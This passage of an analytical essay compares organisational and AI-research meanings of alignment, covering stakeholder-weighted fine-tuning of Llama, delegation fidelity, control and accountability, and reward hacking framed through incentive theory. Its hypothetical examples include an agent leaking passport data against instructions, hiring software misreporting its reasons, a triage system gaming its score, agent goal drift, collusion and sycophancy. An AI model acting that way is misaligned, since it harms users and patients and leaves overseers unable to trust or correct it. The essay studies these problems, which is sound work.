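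The weights θ add up to 1 and express how much the firm cares about each group. The parameter ρ controls how easily a gain to one group makes up for a loss to another. When ρ is 1, the formula adds up the weighted amounts, and lower values favour decisions that spread the benefits more evenly.

In one of Foster and Rawski's scenarios, for example, a wage of $8.19 gives shareholders $14.86 and employees $9.89. A wage of $7.07 gives shareholders $20.29 and employees $4.46. Customers and society fare the same at both wages, so this simplified calculation leaves them out.

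| Weight on shareholders | Weight on employees | ρ | Score at $8.19 | Score at $7.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 13.8 | 16.2 |

A lower wage only moves money from employees to shareholders, so with equal weights and ρ at 1, the formula gives both wages the same score. With ρ lowered to 0.5, the higher wage scores better because it divides the money more evenly. Moving most of the weight to shareholders then makes the lower wage score better.

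The full formula has a problem that this example avoids. Society's W is always negative in these scenarios, and a negative number raised to a power such as 0.75 or 0.25 has no real value. Foster and Rawski use those powers for the two types of firm that give society any weight, and they don't explain how they calculated the scores. This is awkward because the method's main attraction is that it expresses a firm's values exactly.

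In all three studies, a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, acted as the manager. Each scenario gave it two to five options for a wage, a price and quantity, or a level of pollution control, and listed each option's effect on every group in dollars. Foster and Rawski then estimated which weights best explained the model's choices.

In the first study, the model made 1,000 decisions without information about the firm's industry or aims. In the second, its instructions described an industry and a strategic objective suited to a profit-maximising firm, a "symmetric" firm that balances everyone's welfare, or a non-profit. In the third, Foster and Rawski fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each type of firm. They trained each copy on 10,000 scenarios to prefer an answer that defended the formula's best option over one that defended another option, then tested it on 1,000 new scenarios.

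| | Shareholders | Employees | Customers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No context** | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| **Profit-maximising firm**: target | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Described in instructions | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Symmetric firm**: target | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Described in instructions | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
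| Fine-tuned | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| **Non-profit**: target | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Described in instructions | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Adding up the weight given to the wrong groups allows a rough comparison of the methods. With instructions alone, the total was 43% for the profit-maximising firm, 26% for the symmetric firm and 30% for the non-profit. Fine-tuning reduced these totals to 27%, 10% and 21%.

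Fine-tuning therefore helped, but the models did not learn the formula accurately. Foster and Rawski had predicted that the fine-tuned weights would be statistically indistinguishable from the targets. Nine of the twelve differed significantly, though one of those by only 0.001. The non-profit's model still gave shareholders 14% of the weight, when the target was zero. Foster and Rawski call this "mixed support", a more cautious description than the one in their abstract.

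The comparison also gives fine-tuning an advantage, because the instructions described each firm only in general terms, without the weights, while the training examples came from the exact formula. Nobody tested instructions that included the weights.

In the second study, Foster and Rawski report that the weight given to employees fell under the profit-maximising description, but their estimates show it rising from 0.38 to 0.41, a change too small to be statistically significant. The sample instructions they print for a for-profit firm also end with a direction for the model to explain why the option with the highest shareholder return is best. If the model received that line during the test, the description was much less subtle than they suggest.

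Even so, this work stays closer to AI research than Ghasemaghaei's does, because it has an explicit objective, a procedure that trains a model towards it, and a test, which the models partly failed. The main change is that the objective now represents a firm's aims. Foster and Rawski acknowledge that real firms often can't predict how a decision will affect each group, and that their leaders may not have a coherent set of weights to write down.

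### What users believe they authorised

*Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* (2026) shifts the standard for alignment from the organisation to the person who delegates a task. Its Delegated Agency Theory starts from the observation that users judge an AI agent by its speed and results, but also by whether it stayed within the goals, limits and permissions they gave it and whether they can correct problems afterwards.

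The central concept is *delegation fidelity*, which the paper defines as users' "perceived alignment" between two things: the delegation contract they believe they set and the behaviour they later experience. According to the theory, fidelity depends on four features of the design:

- how well the contract specifies the task
- how well the system's abilities suit the setting
- how visible the controls are
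- how easily the user can recover from a mistake

Higher fidelity should then improve users' opinion of the system and make them more likely to keep using it. The paper also outlines a user Delegation Quality Index to measure how well a delegation is designed, but leaves its validation to future research.

Both sides of this comparison depend on the user's point of view. Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to book a trip for under $500 without sharing anyone's passport details. The agent finds a $450 flight but sends the passport details to three travel sites. If the manager never finds out, fidelity is high even though the agent disobeyed the instruction. Fidelity is low if the manager does find out, even if the manager had ticked a box allowing the agent to share the details and forgotten about it.

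The second case also shows why a designer might want to measure users' perceptions. A record of permissions is reliable only if users understood the form that produced it. If hundreds of users feel that an agent exceeded its authority but the logs show that it complied, the form is probably confusing, and checking only the logs would miss this. But a company that cared only about its fidelity score could raise it by hiding what the agent does.

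### Behaviour, perception and the standard

In these papers, "alignment" can mean that a system's behaviour matches a standard or that people think it does, and a system can be aligned in either sense even if the standard is a bad one.

Philosophers make a similar distinction about trust. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) describe trust as an attitude of the person who trusts, and trustworthiness as a property of whoever or whatever they trust. Someone can therefore trust an assistant that doesn't deserve it. Manzini and colleagues accept that people have to act on the evidence they have, but the assistant's actual trustworthiness is what ultimately matters.

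Hiring software can meet any one of the three conditions while failing the other two:

| What happens | Behaviour matches policy | Recruiters think it does | Policy is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy excludes anyone with a career break of over six months, which shuts out many parents. The software applies it exactly, but recruiters misread some dates and think it doesn't. | Yes | No | No |
| The policy is the same, but the software actually favours CVs that repeat the job advert's wording. It attaches a note about career breaks to every rejection, and recruiters believe the notes. | No | Yes | No |
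| The policy is to choose people by a fair test of the skills the job needs. The software favours younger applicants instead, and recruiters notice. | No | No | Yes |

Ghasemaghaei's study measures how people react to an apparent mismatch, and delegation fidelity is defined as a perception. Foster and Rawski measure behaviour. None of these measurements can show that a policy, a permission or a set of weights is good.

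Measuring behaviour against a company's values is possible but harder than it sounds. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, tested three small language models on 800 workplace scenarios. Each scenario involved some of 21 organisational values, such as confidentiality, integrity and innovation, and a larger model judged the answers. The small models complied with 87% to 88% of the relevant values when each was counted separately, but they complied with every relevant value in only 61% to 64% of the scenarios. The second figure is lower because a failure on any one value counts against the whole scenario. For example, a model that meets each of three values 87% of the time, independently, meets all three only 66% of the time.

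Listing the relevant values in the instructions raised the stricter score to 67% for one model and 72% for another, but slightly lowered it for the third. Mittal and colleagues then combined the list with a technique that adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, which produced scores of about 70% to 75%.

A system may also reach a company's usual decisions for different reasons. To detect this, Weller and Barkett's *Whose Alignment?* (2026) estimated how much weight an organisation gave each factor in its past decisions. It did the same for language models and compared the two sets of weights on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). On 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases about the right to a fair trial, ten models scored between −0.21 and 0.84. Neither price nor general benchmark results predicted which models would match the court's weighting. When Weller and Barkett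 described that weighting to the lowest-scoring model, its score rose to about 0.70.

This method uses an organisation's past decisions as the standard, whereas Ghasemaghaei uses its stated policy. These standards can conflict. If a firm has a fair recruitment policy but has always hired its managers' friends, software that matches its past decisions will break the policy.

### Company values and people outside the company

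Company values have some advantages as a standard. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises research on value alignment for rarely trying to define values, and says that many researchers fall back on ready-made ones such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A company's policy is at least written down, so an auditor can compare it with what the system did, and employees can point to the sentence they think the system violated. Different organisations can also have good reasons for different values, so a single standard might not suit any of them.

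Managers are also accountable for a company's policy, whereas no one is accountable for "human values" in general. If an AI system sets wages too low, workers can complain to the managers who chose the policy and can change it. Foster and Rawski similarly argue that their formula lets managers trace a disputed decision back to the weights and let the affected groups argue for different ones.

Even when a company writes its values down, people can disagree about what they require. When Mittal and colleagues asked two people to judge whether a sample of answers complied with the relevant values, the two agreed only a little more often than they would have by chance (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A company policy is also incomplete in the way Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe for contracts, and it may not cover a case like the vase.

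A more serious objection is that a system can follow company policy perfectly and still harm people outside the company. In Foster and Rawski's own scenarios, a dollar spent on reducing pollution prevents between $4.50 and $11 of harm to society. A model that had learned the profit-maximising formula perfectly would be fully aligned by the firm's standard, but it would choose the least pollution control on offer, because that spending reduces profit and the formula gives no weight to society.

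Weller and Barkett found a less artificial example in historical German consumer credit decisions. Sex and marital status, counted as one factor, had a weight of 0.16 in the lender's past decisions, and foreign-worker status had a weight of 0.13. These were close to the weights for housing (0.16) and time in a job (0.17). On average, the five language models they tested gave the first two factors less weight than the lender had. A model that matched the lender more closely might have discriminated more.

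The models matched the lender's pattern poorly, scoring between −0.25 and 0.06. Describing the lender's weighting to the models never raised a score above 0.21, partly because they barely changed how they treated the protected characteristics. Weller and Barkett could treat a low score as a fault to correct in the court's case, but for the lender they recommend using the same measurement as an audit, to show what the past policy was before anyone decides whether a machine should copy it.

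Researchers who measure perceptions can miss this kind of harm, depending on whom they ask. Ghasemaghaei surveyed employees, who can notice when a recommendation contradicts the firm's policy. A rejected applicant usually sees neither the recommendation nor the reasons for it, and has no psychological contract with a firm they never joined. If the policy is unfair and the software follows it, employees may see no mismatch, trust the software and rely on it more.

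## Alignment as matching control with accountability

When software unfairly rejects an applicant, a firm can correct the harm only if someone has both the duty and the means to do so. Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) base a theory of alignment on this point in *Taming artificial intelligence* (*Academy of Management Review*). They want people's control over an AI system to match their accountability for it.

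They use "control" to mean that a person understands what is happening, can predict what will happen next and can influence it. They take their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. An accountable person must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as an employer, a regulator or a court, which can question them, judge them and impose consequences.

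Control enables people to prevent harm, and accountability gives them a reason to. People who are accountable can't act without control, and those in control may serve only themselves if nobody holds them accountable. Both problems can arise together when someone in control passes the accountability to someone without control. Grote and colleagues cite some evidence for the general idea that control and accountability should match. One study found that accountability causes less stress when people have more say over their own work. A review by Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability reduces biases in decisions only if people understand those biases.

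### Why adaptive systems weaken control

According to Grote and colleagues, AI is the first technology to be fundamentally reshaped by its own use, because a system can keep learning from new data after release. Developers also struggle to understand their own complex systems. When Google's image software labelled Black people as gorillas, the company reportedly just blocked the category. Outsiders could not tell whether the developers had failed to find a better solution or lacked the resources to look for one.

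Control is also spread among many organisations. One company may supply the data, another the model and a third the finished product, while the customer's use changes how the product behaves. Grote and colleagues therefore sort systems by their "autonomous adaptivity", and give a different division of control and accountability for each level. Here is their scheme applied to an invented hospital triage system, which decides how soon each arriving patient should see a doctor:

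| Adaptivity | Triage system | Who controls the outcomes | Who is accountable for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A score based on a few vital signs | Nurses, if they can see the reasons and make the final decision | Nurses |
| Medium | A model with many parameters that stays fixed after training | Nurses in part, at best; developers in part, by limiting how the hospital uses it | Developers |
| High | A deep neural network that keeps learning from new patients | Developers in part, by constant testing and monitoring | Developers |

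In every row, people are accountable only if they have the conditions they need for control. Developers are also accountable for how the software works. If nobody can give developers enough control over a highly adaptive system, their senior management becomes accountable for how it works instead.

Suppose the hospital starts with a fixed model that sends 200 patients a day to the slower queue, four of them wrongly. The nurses have learned that all four mistakes occur among the 20 or so older patients who arrive without a fever, so they recheck those patients and catch every mistake. The hospital's managers then have the model retrained on new records every week. It still makes four mistakes a day, but now they could be anywhere in the queue. If the nurses only have time to recheck 20 patients and pick them at random, they will catch an average of 0.4 mistakes a day.

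The nurses have lost most of their control because they can no longer predict where the system will go wrong, although they can still overrule it and still sign off on each decision. If a patient dies in the queue and the managers point to a nurse's signature, the managers are passing accountability for their own decision to someone who could do little about it.

The developers could restore some control by freezing the model again, though it would then stop adapting to changes in the hospital's patients. They could also set an *operating envelope*, which restricts a system to conditions it can handle. For example, the system might rank only adults with a full set of vital signs, while nurses rank everyone else.

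The scale combines how hard a system is to explain with whether it changes during use. These weaken control in different ways, and either can occur without the other. A simple score, for example, can change every week. Many of today's language models are deep neural networks whose parameters stay fixed while customers use them, so they fit neither the second row nor the third very well. A buyer would do better to ask about each property separately.

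### Why engineers can't settle this alone

Grote and colleagues don't think better engineering is enough, because decades of research on technology at work found that a system's effects depend on how people understand it and fit it into their jobs. A developer can give nurses an override button, but only the hospital can give them time to use it and promise not to punish them for doing so.

Developers also lack control over much of what they are accountable for. They may have to prevent bias in a system trained on data they did not collect, or explain an algorithm that changes as customers use it. Their employers may push them to release a system before they can test it properly. Grote and colleagues cite the safety researcher who left OpenAI days after the launch of its GPT-4o model. Commercial interests can also affect the design, since a company may profit from selling a complicated model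 when a simpler one would be just as accurate.

Regulators can't fill the whole gap either, because the technology changes too fast for them. Grote and colleagues conclude that the people closest to a system, including its users, have to decide together who controls what and who is accountable for it.

### Negotiating the match

They expect these decisions to come from negotiation. In a *distributive* negotiation, each side treats the other's gain as its own loss, and so tries to get as much control and as little accountability as possible. In an *integrative* negotiation, the parties look for arrangements that benefit them all.

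In the triage case, the developer might agree to warn the hospital before each update and list the groups of patients whose rankings have changed most. The hospital might agree to send back a record of every ranking that nurses overrule. The developer could no longer change the product without notice, and the nurses would have to accept that others will see their decisions. In return, the nurses would know which patients to recheck, and the developer would learn about mistakes before they lead to lawsuits.

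The parties first negotiate when they define the problem the system should solve, and they negotiate again as they learn more during development and use. Risk assessments beforehand, trials in a controlled setting and investigations after a failure all help. The parties can also start from the accountability they want and choose a system to suit it. In one case that Grote and colleagues describe, researchers and a public health agency were developing a Covid-19 contact-tracing tool. After long consultation, they chose a model that everyone involved could understand over a far more complex one that was slightly more accurate.

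Grote and colleagues think matching control with accountability works best under decentralised governance, where all the parties deal with each other under rules they have agreed. Under centralised governance, one firm's managers set the rules and deal with each party separately.

A large, powerful developer may see no reason to share control with a hospital, let alone with its nurses. Grote and colleagues hope that powerful parties will do so once they see that cooperation produces better results for everyone, and once accountability becomes a shared norm. But such a norm is probably least likely to develop where one side is strong enough to ignore it, and their own examples are discouraging. Tesla resisted a US safety regulator's attempts to learn how its Autopilot system worked, and Uber refuses to disclose the algorithms that match its drivers with customers.

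Patients take no part in these talks. Grote and colleagues recognise the people an AI system makes decisions about as a crucial group, but consider that group's interests only indirectly, assuming that a good match between control and accountability will protect them. That may often be true, but a hospital and a developer could also reach an agreement that suits them both and leaves patients worse off.

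### What researchers could test

The theory consists of six propositions, which Grote and colleagues leave for others to test:

1. When control and accountability match, developers and users are more able and more motivated to reduce the risks of AI.
2. A match is more likely when people consider a system's adaptivity early, together with its effects on control and accountability.
3. Decentralised governance makes a match more likely.
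4. Integrative negotiation makes a match more likely.
5. Sharing information and taking the other side's perspective make integrative negotiation more likely.
6. A shared norm of accountability does the same, even when power is very unequal.

The last three propositions would be the easiest to test. Researchers could pair volunteers to negotiate a contract, one as the hospital and the other as the developer, and ask a random half of the pairs to describe each other's duties before they start. Judges who didn't know which pairs had done this could check whether the contract assigned each duty to someone able to carry it out. To test the sixth proposition, researchers could also vary how badly each side needed a deal.

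Testing the first proposition requires a real workplace. A hospital network could randomly assign its emergency departments to four groups. One would get advance notice of changes to the system, which increases control. Another would have to justify its triage decisions to a review panel, which increases accountability. A third would get both, and the fourth neither. The theory predicts that the review panel will help much more where nurses also get the notices. If the panel helped equally with or without the notices, or if the notices worked just as well without the panel, that would be evidence against the theory.

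Such a test should count harm to patients separately, because Grote and colleagues include among the risks of AI some that come from the mismatch itself, such as stress for workers. Reducing the mismatch reduces those risks almost by definition, so a drop in them would give the theory little independent support.

The second and third propositions are harder to test. The second is close to a truism unless researchers specify what counts as early and joint consideration, because people who think about a problem early are more likely to solve it. For the third, a simple comparison of decentralised and centralised organisations could mislead, because those that choose decentralised governance may be more careful in other ways.

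Grote and colleagues also suggest studying different kinds of accountability. One person may have to show what they did, another may have a duty to do the work, and a third may be legally liable. Grote and colleagues speculate that AI systems might eventually take on the first two kinds while people keep the liability. But a system's account of its actions doesn't necessarily give anyone control over those actions.

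### Where this use of "alignment" comes from

When Grote and colleagues discuss aligning people's behaviour with an organisation's goals, they draw on agency theory and on research into how managers control staff. They did not take the word "alignment" from AI research, and they do not mean strategic alignment.

Their reference list includes technical work on explaining AI decisions and testing language models, but none on reward hacking or value alignment. It includes Chris Russell, who writes about explanations, but not Stuart Russell. The closest works they cite to these missing topics are a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks, whose first author is Yoshua Bengio, and the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They cite the article to support the point that a fast-moving technology is difficult to regulate.

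The two groups therefore use the same word by coincidence, though both worry about systems that escape human control. Grote and colleagues don't describe alignment research, so they don't dilute it, but they don't respond to it either.

Other information systems scholars do set out to redefine the technical term. In their conference talk *The Pandemic of AI Agents*, Islam, Bari and colleagues (2026) say they reframe AI alignment "from a purely technical challenge to a fundamental IS Governance issue". Yet their main proposal is technical. Each generation of a model would audit the next, more capable one and serve as a store of human values. This works only if the older model has the right values and can recognise when the newer one lacks them. If the first auditor is badly aligned, its faults can pass to later generations.

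### Norms that change with use

In *Guardrails for Human-AI Ecologies* (*MIS Quarterly*, 2025), Grisold, Berente and Seidel start from the social norms that let groups of people and AI systems work together. Managers can specify norms for familiar situations, but they also have to leave room for new norms to develop in situations nobody planned for.

Grisold and colleagues argue that people and AI agents act on predictions about one another. When everyone behaves as expected, the existing norm gets stronger. When a prediction fails in an uncertain situation, they revise their expectations, and a new norm can develop. Grisold and colleagues therefore recommend that managers design for predictability by building in norms that can evolve, monitoring the results and intervening when necessary.

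Suppose the triage nurses normally recheck any patient who worries them. On a very busy night they accept every ranking, and nothing seems to go wrong. Their colleagues come to expect this, and a few weeks later hardly anyone rechecks a patient. The new norm is predictable but dangerous. Grisold and colleagues address this risk by requiring that new norms do no harm and stay within guardrails that managers set based on values.

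Predictability is also part of what Grote and colleagues mean by control, so the two theories fit together well. But Grisold and colleagues have managers set the guardrails, while Grote and colleagues want everyone involved to negotiate. If the managers' own waiting-time targets encouraged the nurses to stop rechecking, the managers might be slow to see the new norm as harmful.

Some alignment researchers have similar ideas. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) returns to the case for norms made in the 2019 paper on incomplete contracts. It adds that AI systems should adapt as norms change, and that fixed documents such as constitutions are not enough for this. However, Hadfield's standard is the shared judgement of a community, which could condemn a norm that a hospital's managers were happy with.

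### "Ethical misalignment" as gradual deviation

A paper for the 2026 Americas Conference on Information Systems takes change over time as its whole subject. Sekar and Tech (2026) define *ethical misalignment* as the "gradual deviation between intended ethical objectives and emergent system outcomes" that results from a system's continuing adaptation and its interactions. (Dakota State University lists this abstract under the title *Agentic AI as a system within systems*. In the conference's library, Sekar and Tech's paper of that name has a different abstract, about how AI agents become part of an organisation, so the university's listing is probably a mistake.)

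Unlike Grote and colleagues, Sekar and Tech respond to alignment research. They describe it as mostly about making systems pursue intended goals and stay controllable under specified conditions, and argue that this may not explain risks that develop while a system runs continuously.

Their definition would help a hospital whose triage system wrongly delays one patient a day at first, then one more each month until it delays ten a day. A test before launch would have found little wrong, so the hospital has to keep measuring the system against the original standard. But a system can also have a bad goal from the start and wrongly delay ten patients a day from launch. That system would do more harm over the year, and the definition would not cover it because nothing gradually deviated.

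The contrast with alignment research is also too sharp. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured how far agents strayed from their instructions during long tasks. They gave the agents objectives that required incompatible actions, so each choice showed which objective an agent was following. All the agents tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period and something pushed them towards another goal. This seemed to be partly because they increasingly copied patterns from earlier in the task. A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), also deals with how an agent's context can undermine its goals.

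AI researchers have also looked beyond single systems. In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues adapt a method from computational social science to study conflicts among several people and AI agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) warns that individually well-aligned agents can collude, and that auditing any one of them would not reveal it. It proposes remedies that a management scholar would recognize, including monitoring, sanctions and explicit norms.

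Sekar and Tech's definition is still useful because a business cares about outcomes across the whole organisation, and these can worsen over months even if each agent follows its instructions. But the definition attributes this to adaptation and interaction in general. To fix the problem, a manager would need to know whether the system had learned something new, copied its own earlier mistakes or changed how the nurses worked.

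### Who should act, and what went wrong

Suppose the hospital wants urgent patients to see a doctor within ten minutes, and the developer trains the triage system to increase the share of patients labelled urgent who are seen within that time. Forty seriously ill patients arrive each day, and the doctors can reach 30 of them in time. If the system labels all 40 urgent, it scores 75%. If it labels only those 30 urgent, it scores 100%, but the other ten join the ordinary queue, where they may wait for hours.

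This is reward hacking. A good match between control and accountability would not fix it, just as reading every conversation would not fix the electricity operator's assistant. Even if the nurses caught all ten patients every day, the mistake would recur until someone changed the score.

Grote and colleagues say they don't consider "the kind of use for which AI is intended", only what makes that use more likely to succeed. Their theory can identify who should step in when the triage system fails, but it doesn't explain how training on a bad score produces the failure. Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer this kind of explanation in *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*, arguing that groups of AI agents often fail because the agents act on implicit proxies that don't match what people intended.

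Negotiation might still expose a bad proxy. Nurses who helped the hospital and the developer define the problem could well have objected to the waiting-time score. Grote and colleagues also describe research in a hospital where decision-makers struggled to check the accuracy of AI diagnostic tools. The decision-makers wanted to know how the developers had established the "ground truth", the answers counted as correct in training, and how this compared with their own way of making accurate decisions. In effect, they were asking about the proxy. Grote and colleagues treat the episode mainly as a failure of developers and doctors to see each other's perspective. That may be right, but better mutual understanding won't help patients if the answers used in training were wrong.

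An organisational account can include the technical cause. *Opacity, Sycophancy, and the AI Governance Gap* (Aradhyamath, 2026), another talk at the 2026 conference, connects a specific failure of supervision to a specific fault in training. It argues that training on human feedback rewards models for agreeing with users even when the users are wrong. A company can't see inside such a model and gets no warning from it about bad instructions, and staff tend to accept its answers without checking them. Aradhyamath goes too far in claiming that this leaves no meaningful way to correct errors, since a hospital can still compare the system's rankings with what later happened to its patients.

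Aradhyamath nevertheless wants to shift the burden of design from model developers to the organisations that use the models. A hospital can do part of the work, for example by having nurses record their own judgement before they see the system's, but it can't stop a model from learning to agree with people if the developer's training keeps rewarding agreement.

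## Reward hacking and the management study of bad incentives

A language model can learn to agree with people because raters reward agreement. Management scholars and economists described the same pattern in employees decades earlier and worked out some of its mathematics. They wrote about bad incentives and distorted performance measures, and the term "reward hacking" came later, from AI research.

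### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

The management scholar Steven Kerr gave the problem its best-known title in his 1975 *Academy of Management Journal* essay, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Kerr argued that people find out what earns rewards and do it, often neglecting everything else. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but promote them for their research.

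One of Kerr's cases is an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, but customers are more likely to complain about being underpaid than overpaid. The company also had a target of paying claims within two days, and asking a doctor to clarify a doubtful claim took time. New staff soon learned to pay whenever they were in doubt.

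This case fits the core technical meaning of reward hacking in full. The complaint count was a proxy for accuracy, and staff adjusted their work to keep it low. Overpaying kept complaints down but made payments less accurate.

Kerr suggested four causes. Managers like simple, "objective" numbers, they reward behaviour that is easy to see, and they may care more about fairness or morality than about results. The fourth cause is hypocrisy, where the people who set the reward are sometimes getting what they want and only claim to want something else. Amodei and colleagues list no counterpart to hypocrisy because they assume that the designer's stated intent is sincere.

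### Why the records give no warning

Also in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, made a related point about monetary policy. Central banks hoped to steer the economy using statistical relationships they had found involving the money supply. Goodhart observed that such a relationship tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

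Suppose a support worker divides ten hours between closing customers' tickets and fixing the faults that cause them. The worker spends t hours on tickets, closing them at a steady rate, and 10 − t hours on faults. The true value of the work is t(10 − t), since customers need both.

| Hours on tickets (t) | Hours on causes | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
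| 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

As t rises from 0 to 5, the ticket count and the true value rise together. As t rises from 5 to 10, the count doubles while the value falls from 25 to 0.

A manager might have records only from workers who spent between one and four hours on tickets. The value those workers produced rose with the hours, from 9 to 16, 21 and 24, so the ticket count looks like an excellent measure. If the manager pays for tickets, workers will spend more than four hours on them, which the records don't cover. By the formal definition, the ticket count is a hackable proxy over the whole range, but it is unhackable if workers can choose only fixed splits with five hours or less on tickets.

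### How strong the incentive should be

In a 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, a worker divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. A bonus for a measured task makes the worker do more of it, partly by drawing effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. If the unmeasured work matters enough, and people will do some of it without a bonus, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage.

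Suppose the support worker takes pride in the job and would choose the best split, five hours on each task, without any bonus. The employer then adds a bonus of b for each hour's worth of tickets. If the worker maximises t(10 − t) + bt, where t is the hours spent on tickets, they choose t = 5 + b/2. A bonus of 2 moves the worker to six hours on tickets and lowers the true value only from 25 to 24. A bonus of 6 lowers it to 16, and a bonus of 10 to zero.

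A bonus can also help. A worker who dislikes tickets might spend only three hours on them without a bonus, producing a value of 21. If the bonus affects this worker in the same way, so that t = 3 + b/2, a bonus of 4 raises the value to 25. The right bonus therefore depends on what the worker would do without one.

Holmström and Milgrom also proposed giving measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. For example, one person could close tickets for a bonus while another fixed the underlying problems for a set salary. The bonus would then not draw effort away from unmeasured work, because the person earning it would have none to do.

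### What carries over to AI

Training an AI agent puts the same pressure on the proxy. If a developer gives the agent one point for each closed ticket, training will push it towards t = 10, and the developer will get as little warning from past data as the manager did.

Pay, fatigue and fear of dismissal explain why an employee responds to a bonus and also limit that response, but they do not apply to an AI model in training. An employee who closes tickets for ten hours gets tired, may feel bad about neglecting the real faults, and may worry about being fired if a colleague notices. None of this limits training, which continues for as long as the developer runs it. This is one reason to share Kolt's doubts about using ordinary incentives and enforcement on AI agents.

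A fixed wage works as a remedy because workers have other reasons to do the job well, such as pride in it. A model has no such pride, so the closest equivalent may be to train it only lightly on the ticket score and rely on the behavior it learned in earlier training. Dividing the work is easier to copy. A company could use one agent to close tickets and another to fix the underlying problems, though it would still need a good score for the second agent.

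### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's idea to AI directly. Their main result uses four assumptions, which they think no alignment researcher could deny:

1. The quality of a piece of work has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the work has.
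3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to spend.

They then add a specific model of behaviour. The principal gives each dimension i a true weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives each measured dimension a reward weight rᵢ. The agent acts as if its own weights were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for measured dimensions, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for unmeasured ones.

λ ranges from 0 to 1 and describes how much the agent responds to the evaluation rather than to the principal's real aims. Each additional unit of effort on a dimension adds less quality than the one before.

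Wang and Huang prove that such an agent puts less effort than it should into the unmeasured dimensions, and that the principal gets less value as a result. All the weights on unmeasured dimensions shrink by the factor 1 − λ. The weights on measured dimensions either shrink by less or grow, so effort moves towards the measured dimensions. This holds whichever training method the developer used.

The support worker's two tasks show how large the effect can be. Suppose both tasks matter equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the hours spent on it. The evaluation covers only tickets and gives them their true weight. Total value is now the sum of the two qualities, as the model requires, instead of t(10 − t). An ideal agent would spend five hours on each task.

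| λ | Hours on tickets | Hours on causes | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 23% |

Some distortion is inevitable in this model, but it may be too small to matter. The proof that value is always lost also requires the first few minutes on any task to be extremely productive. Without that condition, a task can be so unimportant that even an ideal agent ignores it, so there is no effort on that task for the evaluation to distort.

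A second result concerns agents that use several tools. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds a dimension of quality, and that many pairs of tools add another, because an agent can misuse one tool's output in the next. If every pair adds one, five tools create 15 dimensions and 20 tools create 210. A developer who can run three checks per tool covers all 15 dimensions with five tools, but only 60 of the 210, or 29%, with 20. They predict that the same model will neglect unmeasured quality more as its developer adds tools. Researchers could test this by varying the number of tools.

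### What the translation keeps and omits

This is a real translation of the management theory, because it keeps the mathematics of divided effort and gives results that people can check. The theory may even work better for AI than for employees, because a developer can often calculate how a reward model's score changes with each kind of quality, whereas an employer can't directly observe how much each part of the job matters to a worker.

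Wang and Huang use this to propose a "distortion index", the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the principal's. They say an index below 1 on a measured dimension means the agent puts too little effort into it. This is wrong, because the agent can put in too much effort when another dimension has a lower index. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the evaluation gives tickets a weight of 0.9 instead of 1. The index for tickets is then 0.95, but the agent still spends about 7.8 hours on them instead of five, because the index for causes is only 0.5. A developer should therefore compare the indices with one another, not with 1.

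Their argument also goes too far in treating an evaluation that gives a single score as covering only one dimension. The principal's own aim is a single number too. If a company could score workers on the total value of their day, they would have no reason to neglect either task. The number of scores matters less than whether they leave out something important, and the model builds in that omission by giving unmeasured dimensions no reward.

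In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the employer also chooses how strong the bonus should be, and their most useful advice concerns that choice. In Wang and Huang's model, the evaluation is already in place and only the agent chooses. Their "equilibrium" is the agent's best response to a given score, so a developer can't use the model to decide when to train less hard on that score.

Their method for estimating λ compares the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. This works for an employee who behaves differently when the boss is watching, or for a reward-seeking model. But training can also make a model neglect causes out of habit, even when nobody is evaluating it. Such a model would behave the same way in both conditions, so its estimated λ would be close to zero.

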